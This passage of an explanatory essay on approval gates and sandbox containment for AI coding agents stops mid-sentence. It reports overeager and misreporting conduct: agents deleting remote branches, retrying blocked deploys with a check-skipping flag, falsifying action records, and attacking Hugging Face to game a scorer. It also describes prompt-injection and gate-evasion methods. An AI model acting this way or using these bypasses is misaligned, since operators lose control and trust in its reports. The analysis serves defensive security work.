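# Approval gates for AI agents: what they prevent, what they cannot, and how to contain the agent

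## What an approval gate is and what it reads

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program called the harness. The model produces only text, and the harness acts on some of that text by editing a file, fetching a web page or running a command. An approval gate is a check inside the harness. Before an action runs, the gate allows it, refuses it, or refers it to a person or another model to decide.

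Gates matter most for agents that write software, because these agents usually get a shell, a text interface through which a user can make a computer do almost anything. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, all have both a shell and a gate. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) reviews the source code of eleven coding agents, whose safety controls range from almost none to several layers of checks. One of the eleven, Pi, runs any command its model writes unless the user adds an extension to stop it.

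Suppose a developer runs a coding agent directly on a laptop, without a sandbox. The agent has a shell and a project folder to work in. The laptop also holds a file of credentials for the company's cloud account and a GitHub token, a string that lets anyone who has it act as the developer on the code-hosting service GitHub. The developer asks the agent to find out why the tests fail and to clear away whatever the project no longer needs.

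### From the context to the shell

The model never touches the laptop. With a gate added, the cycle that Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for Codex runs like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will work from: standing instructions, the developer's request, and a record of the actions so far with their results.
2. The model reads the context and returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a request in text, for instance the tool name `shell` and the command `ls`.
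3. The gate checks the request.
4. If the request passes, the harness hands the command to the shell, which runs it.
5. The harness appends the output to the context and queries the model again.

An approval gate goes between the code that fetches the model's next request and the code that executes it. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small teaching agent called Ark, whose whole loop takes 18 lines of Python and executes each request ten lines after fetching it. Ark gives its model no shell, only tools to list, read and search files, run the tests and return a patch. The laptop agent does have a shell, so its gate has to judge arbitrary commands.

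Models keep no memory between calls, as Valente explains, so the harness resends the relevant history each time. A web page that the agent read at its third step can therefore still be in the context when the model writes its thirtieth command.

In the default setup of Hermes, and on the developer's laptop, the shell also runs as the developer's own user account, so the operating system treats a command from the agent exactly as if the developer had typed it. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* uses the term "trust envelope" for what an operator hands over by starting the agent, which is typically everything the operator's account can reach. Nobody decided to give the laptop agent the cloud credentials, but it could reach them because they were in the home folder.

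### Allow, refuse or ask

Suppose the model's first command is `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. Claude Code's documentation lists `ls` among the built-in read-only commands that run without a permission prompt. The file names go into the model's context, and the developer may never notice.

Later the model writes `rm -rf ~/old-project`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Hermes compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns, and this one matches the pattern for a recursive delete. According to Nous Research's *Security* page, a user who has set approvals to manual sees the command with four options: allow it once, allow the pattern for the session, allow it always, or deny it. Denial is the default, and the command does not run if the user doesn't answer within 300 seconds. Under the default setting, a second model assesses the flagged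 command first. It approves commands it rates low-risk, refuses those it rates dangerous, and passes uncertain cases to the user.

If the same command comes up in a scheduled job, when nobody is there to answer, Hermes refuses it by default. If the developer once chose "always" for that pattern, Hermes runs it in later sessions without asking. So the outcome depends on the command's text, the settings, and whether someone is there to answer.

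Other agents use much the same scheme under slightly different names. Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules. Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex has rules that mark a command as allowed, needing a prompt or forbidden. After a refusal, the harness puts a message in the context where the command's output would have gone. The model reads this message, the stop signal, before it writes its next step.

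A gate differs from an instruction. The developer could write "never delete folders" in the project's instruction file, and the model would probably comply most of the time, but that sentence is only more text in the model's context. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions affect what the model tries to do, while the rules determine what the program allows. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that organisations that put their standards in the instruction file have only documented an intention.

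### Where the command comes from

A pattern-matching gate reads only the command. The reasons for the command are in the agent's context, which may contain text written by many people.

According to Nous Research, text enters Hermes's context through the operator's messages, web pages, emails, chat messages, files, tool results, and replies from MCP servers (services that plug into an agent through the Model Context Protocol standard). On the laptop, the developer wrote the request, but strangers wrote the README file of the library that the project depends on, the bug report that the agent looked up, and the forum answer it found when it searched for the error message. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text and writes the next command based on the whole sequence. Codex labels each message with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, as Bolin describes, but a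 model can give a stranger's sentence more weight than the label warrants.

Suppose someone has added a sentence to the library's README telling AI agents to do something unrelated to installing the library. If the model complies, the agent has suffered a prompt injection, meaning that instructions planted in content it reads have redirected it from its user's task. Vetting the software that fetches the content does not help much. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned README into the model's context.

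A prompt that the user enters can also carry an attack. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt with a friendly request to run it. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, but it also told Claude Code to read the cloud credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

That figure differs sharply from another that Anthropic reports. On a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The two tests measure different things, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from how the instruction reached the model. Anthropic's defences inside the model rely on what the user wants, and in the exercise the user had pasted the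 text. Even the 0.1% rate offers limited reassurance, because an attacker who can plant text in many places gets many attempts. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that any AI that may encounter untrusted input is vulnerable to prompt injection, and that no agentic system is yet secure against it.

This is why Nous Research describes the command as an "attacker-influenced string", meaning text that an outsider may have shaped through what the model read. Usually no attacker has. But `rm -rf ~/old-project` is the same string whether the developer asked for the deletion, the model misjudged which folder was stale, or a planted sentence suggested it, so a check on the string cannot distinguish these cases.

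### Boundaries, containment and blast radius

People use "security boundary" loosely, but the argument about gates depends on its strict sense, which is a separation that has to hold against someone trying to cross it, so that a crossing counts as a vulnerability. The way a maker handles bug reports can show whether it regards something as a boundary. Under the Hermes policy, anyone who finds a way out of the operating system's isolation should report it privately as a vulnerability. Someone who finds a dangerous command that gets past the approval gate may open an ordinary public issue. The maintainers welcome such reports, since the gate can always catch more patterns, but they issue no security advisory for them.

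Containment limits what an agent can reach, and those limits are enforced outside the agent, whatever it outputs. This is usually done with a sandbox, where the operating system or a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) applies the limits to a process and every process it starts. The University of Vermont's guidance for its Claude Code users distinguishes permission rules from sandboxing by where each is enforced. Claude Code's own process checks the permission rules before a tool runs, while the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the sandbox on shell commands and every process they start, regardless of what the command does.

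OpenAI's Codex has a separate setting for each control. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. Lecture slides from UT Austin present the same two controls as questions that apply to every permission system, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?"

What the agent can access also limits how much damage it can do. Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The blast radius is the upper limit on that damage, given the agent's access. For the laptop agent, it covers the developer's home folder, but most of it is outside the laptop, in every repository the GitHub token can write to and whatever the cloud credentials control, which might include a production database.

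An approval gate makes some damaging commands less likely to run, but it leaves the token and the credentials in place. Containment limits how much damage the agent can do. In Anthropic's example, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or a model that has found an unexpected route to its goal.

### What Nous Research claims for Hermes

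The best-known wording of the claim about gates describes a denylist, which is slightly narrower than a gate. Hermes has two tools for changing files, and both check a denylist of protected paths, including the folders that hold login keys and cloud credentials. If the model tries to write to one of those paths, the tool returns an error, almost always without prompting the user. On its *Security* page, Nous Research writes that this denylist "reduces accidental damage and gives models a clear stop signal". It adds that the denylist is not a sandbox for a hostile or compromised agent, because it covers the file tools, while the shell runs as the same user and can still reach the same files.

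Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* describes both the rules that block shell commands and the detector that triggers approval prompts for dangerous patterns as guardrails against an "honest-but-wrong agent". For containment, it recommends running the commands in an isolated environment.

The security policy is the most categorical of the three documents: "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." (An LLM is a large language model.) Nous Research lists the approval gate first among the components that do not count as containment, before pattern scanners and lists of permitted tools. All of them are heuristics, meaning rules or classifiers that are often right but not guaranteed to catch every case. The gate is meant to catch a cooperative agent's mistakes. Consistent with this policy, Hermes skips the dangerous-command check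 when commands run in a container, because it treats the container as the boundary.

The company's vocabulary is less consistent. The first paragraph of the *Security* page would mislead a reader who stopped there, because it claims to cover every "security boundary" and includes command approval among them. Under the policy, the gate is not a security boundary.

Other makers agree with the policy. Anthropic warns that a rule denying a shell command or prompting for approval covers the form of the command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Pi's documentation, as quoted by Barbaste and colleagues, explains that Pi has no built-in sandbox because a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". These statements are some evidence that gates are not security boundaries, but makers benefit from saying so because it leaves them fewer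 flaws to answer for. The claim therefore also needs support from how gates work.

By default, Hermes runs commands directly on the host, which here is the developer's laptop. Barbaste and colleagues found no operating-system isolation in its tools, so a user who wants containment has to run the commands elsewhere or put the whole agent in a sandbox. Nous Research considers the default setup outside its supported security posture once the agent takes in content that the operator does not control, such as the open web or inbound email. An agent that reads strangers' READMEs and forum answers is outside that posture from its first working day, and only heuristics protect the cloud credentials from what those pages contain.

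## What the gate does against accidents and against attackers

How well a heuristic protects those credentials depends on why the agent tries to access them. If the agent misread its task, the command is just a mistake, but an attacker who planted instructions may have chosen the command because the gate will miss it.

### Five sources of harm

In its article on containment, Anthropic sorts the risks by where they start. A user may misuse the agent, through malice or carelessness. The model may misbehave and do harm nobody asked for. Or an outsider may attack through the tools, files and network connections the agent uses.

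Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* groups the causes of dangerous actions differently, because it describes a check that compares each action with what the user wants. It lists four: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a misaligned model, which typically means one that pursues a goal of its own. It omits user misuse, presumably because such a check has little basis for blocking a harmful action that the user wants. Adding user misuse gives five causes.

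On the laptop, user misuse might be a developer telling the agent to run a destructive command that they copied from a forum and don't understand. An approval prompt gives a careless developer a chance to reconsider, but a malicious developer will approve the command anyway.

In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it mistakes a shared database for a test copy, or a colleague's branch (a separate line of work on the code) for its own. In an overeager action, the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes one in which a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" and it moved to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In another, Claude uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, it attempted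 migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness but also traces the first to a misinterpreted instruction, so the two categories can overlap.

Accidents are harmful actions by an agent that is trying to do its user's task, and the kind of accident rarely matters for the gate. Prompt injection and misalignment produce a compromised or hostile agent, which serves an attacker's goal or its own and may choose commands that will pass the gate. Anthropic notes that the defence is the same in every case, which is to block the action. That is true of any single action, but the odds of blocking it are very different for an accident than for a hostile or compromised agent.

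### What has gone wrong so far

The first systematic study of the damage, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), covers only files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent with no approval prompts.) The study gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Users had filed 205 of the reports as GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

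Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated damage. Across the confirmed harms and demonstrated attacks, agents overwrote files in 44% of cases and deleted them in 39%, and secrets leaked in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42%. Where a report made the outcome clear, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. An operator therefore can't count on the agent to notice the damage or on a backup to undo it, which is a good argument for checking actions before they run.

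Zhong and colleagues trace the causes to the model, the harness and the user, and one report can have several causes. The model contributed to 168 reports. In 130 of them, it departed from the user's intent by pursuing the wrong goal, taking the right one too far, or using a tool incorrectly. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another tried to delete a file named with a single tilde, which the shell reads as the user's home folder, and deleted that folder instead. In 56 reports, the model failed to follow an instruction, sometimes because the harness had dropped it from the context while shortening a long session. Prompt injection was involved in 21 reports.

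Failures of the harness contributed to 218 reports, and failures in the user's review of actions contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the agent was running with automatic approval.

These counts are not rates, and they can't show how often gates work, because hardly anyone files a report when a gate stops a bad command. The harness figure is probably inflated, because a report about a flaw in a guardrail counts as a harness failure almost by definition. The 21 injections are more likely an undercount, since victims may not notice that their credentials were stolen. Even so, wrong actions outnumber injections by six to one, so accidents are a large part of the harm people suffer from agents.

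In benchmarks, agents also take overeager actions on harmless requests. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a set of tasks that an agent can complete without exceeding its authority. In one, three of the four agents tested destroyed a leftover settings file. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), describes a benchmark of 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took unrequested actions much more often than OpenHands, whose framework asks before it continues. This supports asking fairly directly, although the products differ in other ways. Agents also depend on the user to state the limits. In the same benchmark, removing one explicit statement of scope raised Claude Code's overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1%.

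*SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks across the agents and models it tested. Its scenarios adapt to draw out this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work is presumably lower.

### The arithmetic of accidents

Suppose that over a few months an agent without a gate would run *N* destructive commands by accident. A gate's patterns flag a share *c* of them, which is its coverage. The person answering the prompts approves a share *a* of the flagged ones anyway. The gate then stops a share *c*(1 − *a*), and the number that get through is

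*N*(1 − *c*(1 − *a*)).

If *N* = 20, *c* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.25, which are illustrative values rather than measurements, the patterns flag 16 of the 20 commands, and the developer wrongly approves 4 of those 16. The 4 commands that no pattern matched also get through, so the total is 8 instead of 20.

So a mediocre list of patterns and a rather careless reviewer still prevent 12 of the 20 accidents on average. Better patterns and better attention help about equally. Raising coverage to 0.9 would reduce the average number of commands that get through from 8 to 6.5, and halving the careless approvals would reduce it to 6. But if the reviewer approved nine flagged commands in ten, 18.4 of the 20 would run, and the patterns would make little difference.

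The formula counts commands without measuring the damage each would do, and the four that no pattern matched could include the worst of the twenty. It is also accurate only if the agent does something harmless in place of a stopped command, and if future accidents resemble the ones used to measure *c*.

That last assumption is reasonable for accidents. Models tend to write the same command in the same form, and a maintainer who learns of a new kind of accident can add a pattern for it. Nothing in the agent's situation makes its next mistake more likely to be one the list misses.

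### When someone picks the command to fit the gap

An attacker looks for commands that the gate misses. Coverage of 0.8 means that the patterns caught 80% of the commands that agents wrote without regard to the gate. It doesn't measure how well the patterns catch commands chosen to evade them. A shell usually offers many ways to get the same effect, and an attacker needs only one that the gate doesn't flag. If the attacker can find one, effective coverage is zero, even if measured coverage was 99%.

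Hermes is open source, so an attacker could read its patterns and test commands against them to find one they miss before planting a sentence in a README. The gate is still worth having because it may catch crude attacks written without it in mind, but an operator can't know in advance that the attacks will be crude.

Stopping only some incidents is also less useful against attackers than against accidents. Each accident does its own damage, so cutting 20 accidents to 8 is a gain. But a thief needs to steal the cloud credentials only once, so eight successful thefts are hardly better for the developer than twenty.

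### Trying again

Some gates use a second model, called a reviewing model, to approve or refuse the agent's actions in place of a person. An attacker has no list of the harmful actions this model would wrongly approve, but can look for them through repeated attempts.

Say the reviewer misses a dangerous action with probability *p*. It catches one try with probability 1 − *p*, and catches all of *n* independent tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

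1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Anthropic measured a miss rate of 5.7% for Claude Code's reviewer on synthetic attempts to send data out. Claude Code stops the session after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total. At that miss rate, an attacker's chance of at least one success is 16% after 3 tries and 69% after 20. A better reviewer mostly delays a success, since even with a miss rate of 1%, the chance passes 50% at the 69th try.

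Independence is a strong assumption here, because it means that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened to the tries before it. In practice, some attacks get past a given check more easily than others. If a check always missed the same 5.7% of commands and always caught the rest, an attacker would gain nothing by repeating a command that had failed. When the miss rate varies from case to case, putting its average into the formula overstates the share of cases in which an attacker eventually succeeds, because the curve flattens as *p* rises. The formula can also understate that share, because an attacker who sees what failed can make the next try better.

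The prompt injection results from Gray Swan, the company behind the benchmark figures for Claude Opus 4.7, allow a rough test. They measure attacks on the model rather than on a gate, but the same formula should apply if the attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for an older model.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
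|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | about 10% | 5 to 6% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula is close after ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success after a hundred, probably because attacks succeeded early in some scenarios and almost always failed in others. The Opus 4.7 row is less informative than it looks, because a true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1%, and with 0.06% the formula would predict the measured figure almost exactly.

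Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on Opus 5, against 5.5% on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The browser result is excellent, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit may not apply in practice, because attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

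### Hostile agents in 2026

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 makes such behavior harder to treat as hypothetical.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines how agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to join the attack. An oversight in the benchmark had left many with impossible tasks, and they had started looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows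 that they recognised the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

Some agents also worked on falsifying the record of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, the record showed a different command from the one that had run, though every case METR found was a small trial. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but any reviewer that relies on a record of commands would be vulnerable to the same deception.

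METR's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. Their remit did not include the effectiveness of safeguards, so the investigation can't show how well an approval gate would have worked. The setting was also very different from an agent fixing tests on a laptop, because the agents were asked to break into software and the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. But such incidents are not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

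Controlled tests show large differences between models. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that puts agents in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that, across more than 1,700 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 misused credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 25.8% of them and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rate for Mythos 5.2 and three other recent models was between 0.6% and 1.6%.

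### Overeager or hostile?

When agents use credentials from outside the sandbox, much of this is probably overeagerness rather than an attack. In Anthropic's test, the agent gets a routine system administration task in a sandbox with an easily found flaw, and something that would help with the task lies outside. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that the test separates whether the agent looked or reached outside, whether it used what it found, and whether it misused it, meaning that no reasonable reading of the scenario would permit that use. Recent Claude models reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios, far more often than they misused what was there.

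In a typical case, according to Clubic, the agent is still working for its user when it reads a credential outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, on the assumption that its task allows this. When the researchers described the sandbox and set out six rules, the models reached outside 68 to 96% less often, and recent ones did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. This drop also suggests that the agents weren't trying to escape, since an agent intent on escaping would have little reason to follow a written rule. Mythos 5, however, still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

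These rates do not estimate what happens in real use, since Anthropic built the scenarios to tempt the models and ran them without its products' safeguards. The recent models also suspected a test in 43 to 67% of scenarios, more often than the older ones. The researchers can't tell whether this suspicion or their training makes the models hold back.

Accidents and attacks are harder to tell apart when models are more capable. Anthropic observes that such models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its models have left a sandbox to finish a task, and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In an example Anthropic adapts from its incident log, a check blocked an agent from deploying some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. No attacker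 was involved, and the agent had no goal beyond the user's task, but it treated the refusal as an obstacle to get around.

An agent that does this breaks the assumption that a stopped command stays stopped. Let *r* be the share of stopped actions that the agent then achieves by another route. The number of harmful actions that get through becomes

*N*(1 − *c*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)).

With the earlier illustrative inputs and *r* = 0.5, 14 of the 20 get through rather than 8. At *r* = 1, all 20 get through, and the gate has only slowed the agent down. For a well-meaning agent, *r* depends on the model and on the wording of the refusal. If an attacker controls the agent and has alternatives ready, *r* could be close to 1.

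## Why inspecting a command cannot confine an agent

Adding patterns to a gate cannot close every gap an attacker could exploit. Nous Research acknowledges this for Hermes: "Shell is Turing-complete; a denylist over shell strings is structurally incomplete." *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a guard for agents' actions, also calls the limit of fixed rules structural. Turing-completeness is only part of the reason. There are five separate obstacles, and the first would remain even if the gate had unlimited computing power.

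### The text does not settle the effect

A command's effect depends on its text and on the state of the machine that runs it. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) writes this effect as Eff(*s*, *σ*), where *s* is the command and *σ* is the state. The state consists of the project folder, the files outside it, and the settings that the shell passes to each program.

Suppose a command *s* is harmless in state *σ*₁ and harmful in state *σ*₂. A gate that reads only *s* must either allow it in both states or block it in both, so it is wrong in one of them. Better analysis of *s* cannot fix this, because the text of the command does not show which state the system is in.

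Commands like this are routine. The laptop agent has to find out why the tests fail, so it may run them thirty times in an afternoon. The command is the same each time, but it executes whatever the test files contain at that moment, and the agent has been editing those files.

Even when the text of a command shows what it will do, the gate has to interpret it exactly as the shell will. Li tested the checkers of eight coding agents by giving each one a command, running it in an isolated container, and recording which programs started and which files changed. The study found 17 distinct causes of failure. Sometimes the checker and the shell divided the text differently, so the shell ran something that had not been checked. In other cases the checker identified the right program but not everything its arguments would make it do. In 9 to 47 of 55 test cases, each checker approved a supposedly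 read-only program with arguments that made it write files or start other programs.

Zhong and colleagues also conclude from their incident reports that filters on command strings are unreliable, because they don't target a command's effects on files. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) found that 69.0 to 98.6% of 1,709 real denylists, which people wrote for themselves, fail to fully block operations they aim to block.

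### What Rice's theorem adds

Even a gate that reads everything relevant, including the files and settings, still has to work out what the command will do.

A language is Turing-complete if it can express any computation that a computer can perform, given enough time and memory. Shell languages are Turing-complete, as are Python and JavaScript, which coding agents use constantly. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is that no algorithm can correctly decide any non-trivial property of behaviour for every program in such a language. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, such as deleting the credentials file.

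The proof for this example is short:

1. Suppose a checker always answers, and always correctly, whether a command will delete the credentials file.
2. Take any program *P* that only calculates and never touches that file. Build a command that runs *P* and then deletes the file.
3. This command deletes the file if *P* finishes, and never gets that far if *P* runs forever.
4. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

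Any real checker must therefore miss some harmful commands or refuse some harmless ones, though its designers can choose which. The Linux kernel, for example, accepts certain small programs from users, but first runs them through a verifier that rejects whatever it cannot show to be safe. Apart from bugs in the verifier, this keeps out all harmful programs, along with some harmless ones. Inspection this strict can confine a program, but a coding agent would find it hard to work under, because the checker would reject most test suites and build scripts.

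Hermes makes this trade in one narrow case. When it runs as a supervised service on macOS, it blocks commands that register background jobs, whatever the job is, because one of those jobs might restart Hermes. Nous Research acknowledges that the rule also blocks unrelated scheduled jobs.

The theorem doesn't establish how often a checker will be wrong, and most of the commands that agents write are easy to judge. Strictly, it doesn't apply to a real computer, because real memory is finite and a checker could in principle trace every state the machine might enter. But a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2^137,000,000,000 such states, too many to trace in practice. It is more realistic to run the command on a copy of the machine and watch what happens, but this requires the operator to build a sandbox, and it works only if the copy matches the original, including the replies it gets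 from the network.

So the theorem matters more for attacks than for accidents, which mostly involve ordinary commands. It shows that no gate can stop every harmful command without also holding some harmless ones for approval.

### Between the check and the run

A verdict that is correct when a command is checked may be wrong by the time the command runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Hermes may wait minutes for a user's answer, and in that time a process that the agent started earlier may still be changing files that the command will use.

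Remembered approvals lengthen the gap between approval and execution from minutes to months, because a command the developer once approved with "always" may later act on different files. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial whose design principles are still in use, Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an authority check. They added that when someone's authority changes, the system must update any remembered results.

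Hermes reads its list of permanent approvals at startup, so a pattern that the user deletes from the list usually stays approved in a running session until a restart. Nous Research documents this and tells users to restart if they removed a pattern for safety reasons.

### Routes that never reach the gate

The Hermes gate checks commands on their way to the shell, but the agent can act in other ways. Nous Research lists several that run in the agent's own process or start from it:

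- the tool that executes Python scripts
- MCP servers
- plugins
- hooks, which are handlers that run at set events
- skills, which are add-on packages that can contain code.

A script run by the Python tool can delete files or start programs directly, and the gate doesn't check those calls against its patterns. In some kinds of session, Hermes asks once for approval of the whole script. This partly closes the gap, but the person approving it has to predict what a program will do, which is much harder than reading one command.

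An agent can also bypass rules on its other tools by using the shell. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 incident reports, of which 147 involved a failed guardrail. In 77 of those 147, the harness had rules for its built-in tools that did not apply to shell commands.

The hardest route to close is one where the agent does nothing at the moment of harm. Writing files is a coding agent's job, and a developer's laptop has many trusted programs, such as test runners and build tools, that execute files from the project folder. The agent saves a file, which looks like any other edit. When the developer later runs one of those programs, it executes the file's contents with the developer's full access. The gate had no dangerous command to flag. A sandbox may not help either, because sandboxes differ in which of these routes they cover.

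### A gate within reach of what it judges

In the default setup, the gate is part of the agent's program. Its code, rules and list of permanent approvals are files owned by the developer's account, and the agent's commands run under that same account. A plugin has even more direct access to the gate because it shares the gate's memory.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* applies this to harnesses in general. Users can extend and rewrite many harnesses, and a layer designed for modification "cannot reliably enforce controls against its own modification". NVIDIA develops OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, so it benefits if operators accept this argument, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

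A gate's coverage is therefore not constant. If a command gets past the gate and weakens it, the gate will cover a smaller share of later commands, possibly none. Accidents will rarely weaken the gate, but doing so is an obvious first step for an attacker.

A gate can also weaken other controls. In one of the eight products that Li tested, a command that matched one of the user's allow rules ran without the operating-system sandbox that the user had switched on. With the sandbox on and no such rules, 83 test cases designed to cause forbidden changes produced no lasting change to any file. Developers should therefore keep approval separate from sandboxing, so that approving a command never loosens the sandbox.

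### The reference monitor

All this would have been familiar to the US Air Force in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer on which any of them could write and run programs, and it asked a panel how to make that safe. The panel's report, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

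1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An approval gate inside the harness fails the first requirement, that it be tamperproof, because it shares a process and an account with the agent. It fails the second, that it always be invoked, because some routes bypass the shell tool. The third, that it be small enough to analyze completely, is harder to meet than the short list of patterns suggests. The gate's verdict is right only if its assumptions about the shell and every program the shell can start are right, so a complete analysis would have to cover the shell and those programs too. Anderson rejected a commercial operating system of the day on similar grounds, because its supervisor program and supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

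Saltzer and Schroeder turn the second requirement into the principle of complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object. They also call for fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They reason that if the designer of such a system forgets a rule, someone is refused and complains. If the system instead permits everything except what a rule forbids, a forgotten rule leaves access open, and nobody may notice. A denylist of dangerous commands works in this second way.

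Both works also distinguish preventing mistakes from providing security, as Nous Research does for Hermes. According to Anderson, the designers of existing systems had assumed a benign environment, so their controls were there "to contain accidents or errors". Saltzer and Schroeder observe that features for preventing mistakes can be good enough that any remaining breach is probably deliberate, but they think it wrong to claim that such features provide any security. A good approval gate can likewise prevent mistakes without securing the system against deliberate breaches.

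Teams hired to break into computers had succeeded every time, and owners had then fixed the flaws the teams found. Anderson's panel pointed out that these fixes did not show that no flaws remained, and that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. Similarly, a gate whose maintainers add a pattern after each report gets better at catching accidents, but nobody can tell from the list of fixes how much it still misses.

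### Allowlists, better parsing and typed tools

Much of the argument so far concerns denylists, whose worst property is that they let through any command their designers didn't anticipate. An allowlist requires the user's approval for such commands. Salesforce's coding agent, Agentforce Vibes, uses a strict one. According to Salesforce, it approves a chain of commands automatically only if every command is on the user's safe list. It always requires approval for commands that pipe output into another program or redirect it to a file, even if the list permits them.

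An allowlist is an improvement, and fail-safe defaults are reason enough to prefer it. But it usually approves the name of a program, perhaps with some of its arguments, and the harm comes from what the program then does. The supposedly read-only programs in Li's tests were on the allowlists. A useful list for a coding agent also has to include the command that runs the tests, which means approving in advance whatever the test files contain. An operator can leave that command off the list, but then the agent asks for approval dozens of times a day.

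Another proposal is to parse commands instead of matching patterns. LM Studio's *How Auto Review works in Bionic* (2026) describes an analyser that parses each command, extracts the capabilities it would use, and compares the command with an extensive list of known safe ones. *CARE* (2026) reports that its own verifier of this kind takes milliseconds on most commands and raises few false alarms. The paper argues that the verifier covers a point that general-purpose guardrails miss, but still calls sandboxing necessary.

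Parsing addresses only part of the first obstacle. If the gate and the shell use different parsers, they can interpret the same command differently, and 7 of the 17 causes that Li catalogued were of this kind.

Li's own remedy is to get rid of the second reading. A system called ShellPlan translates the command once, from a restricted part of the shell language, into a plan that names each program and its arguments. It checks the arguments against a specification of what each program may do, then starts the programs itself without a shell. What it approved is exactly what it runs. The results are the best argument for inspection so far:

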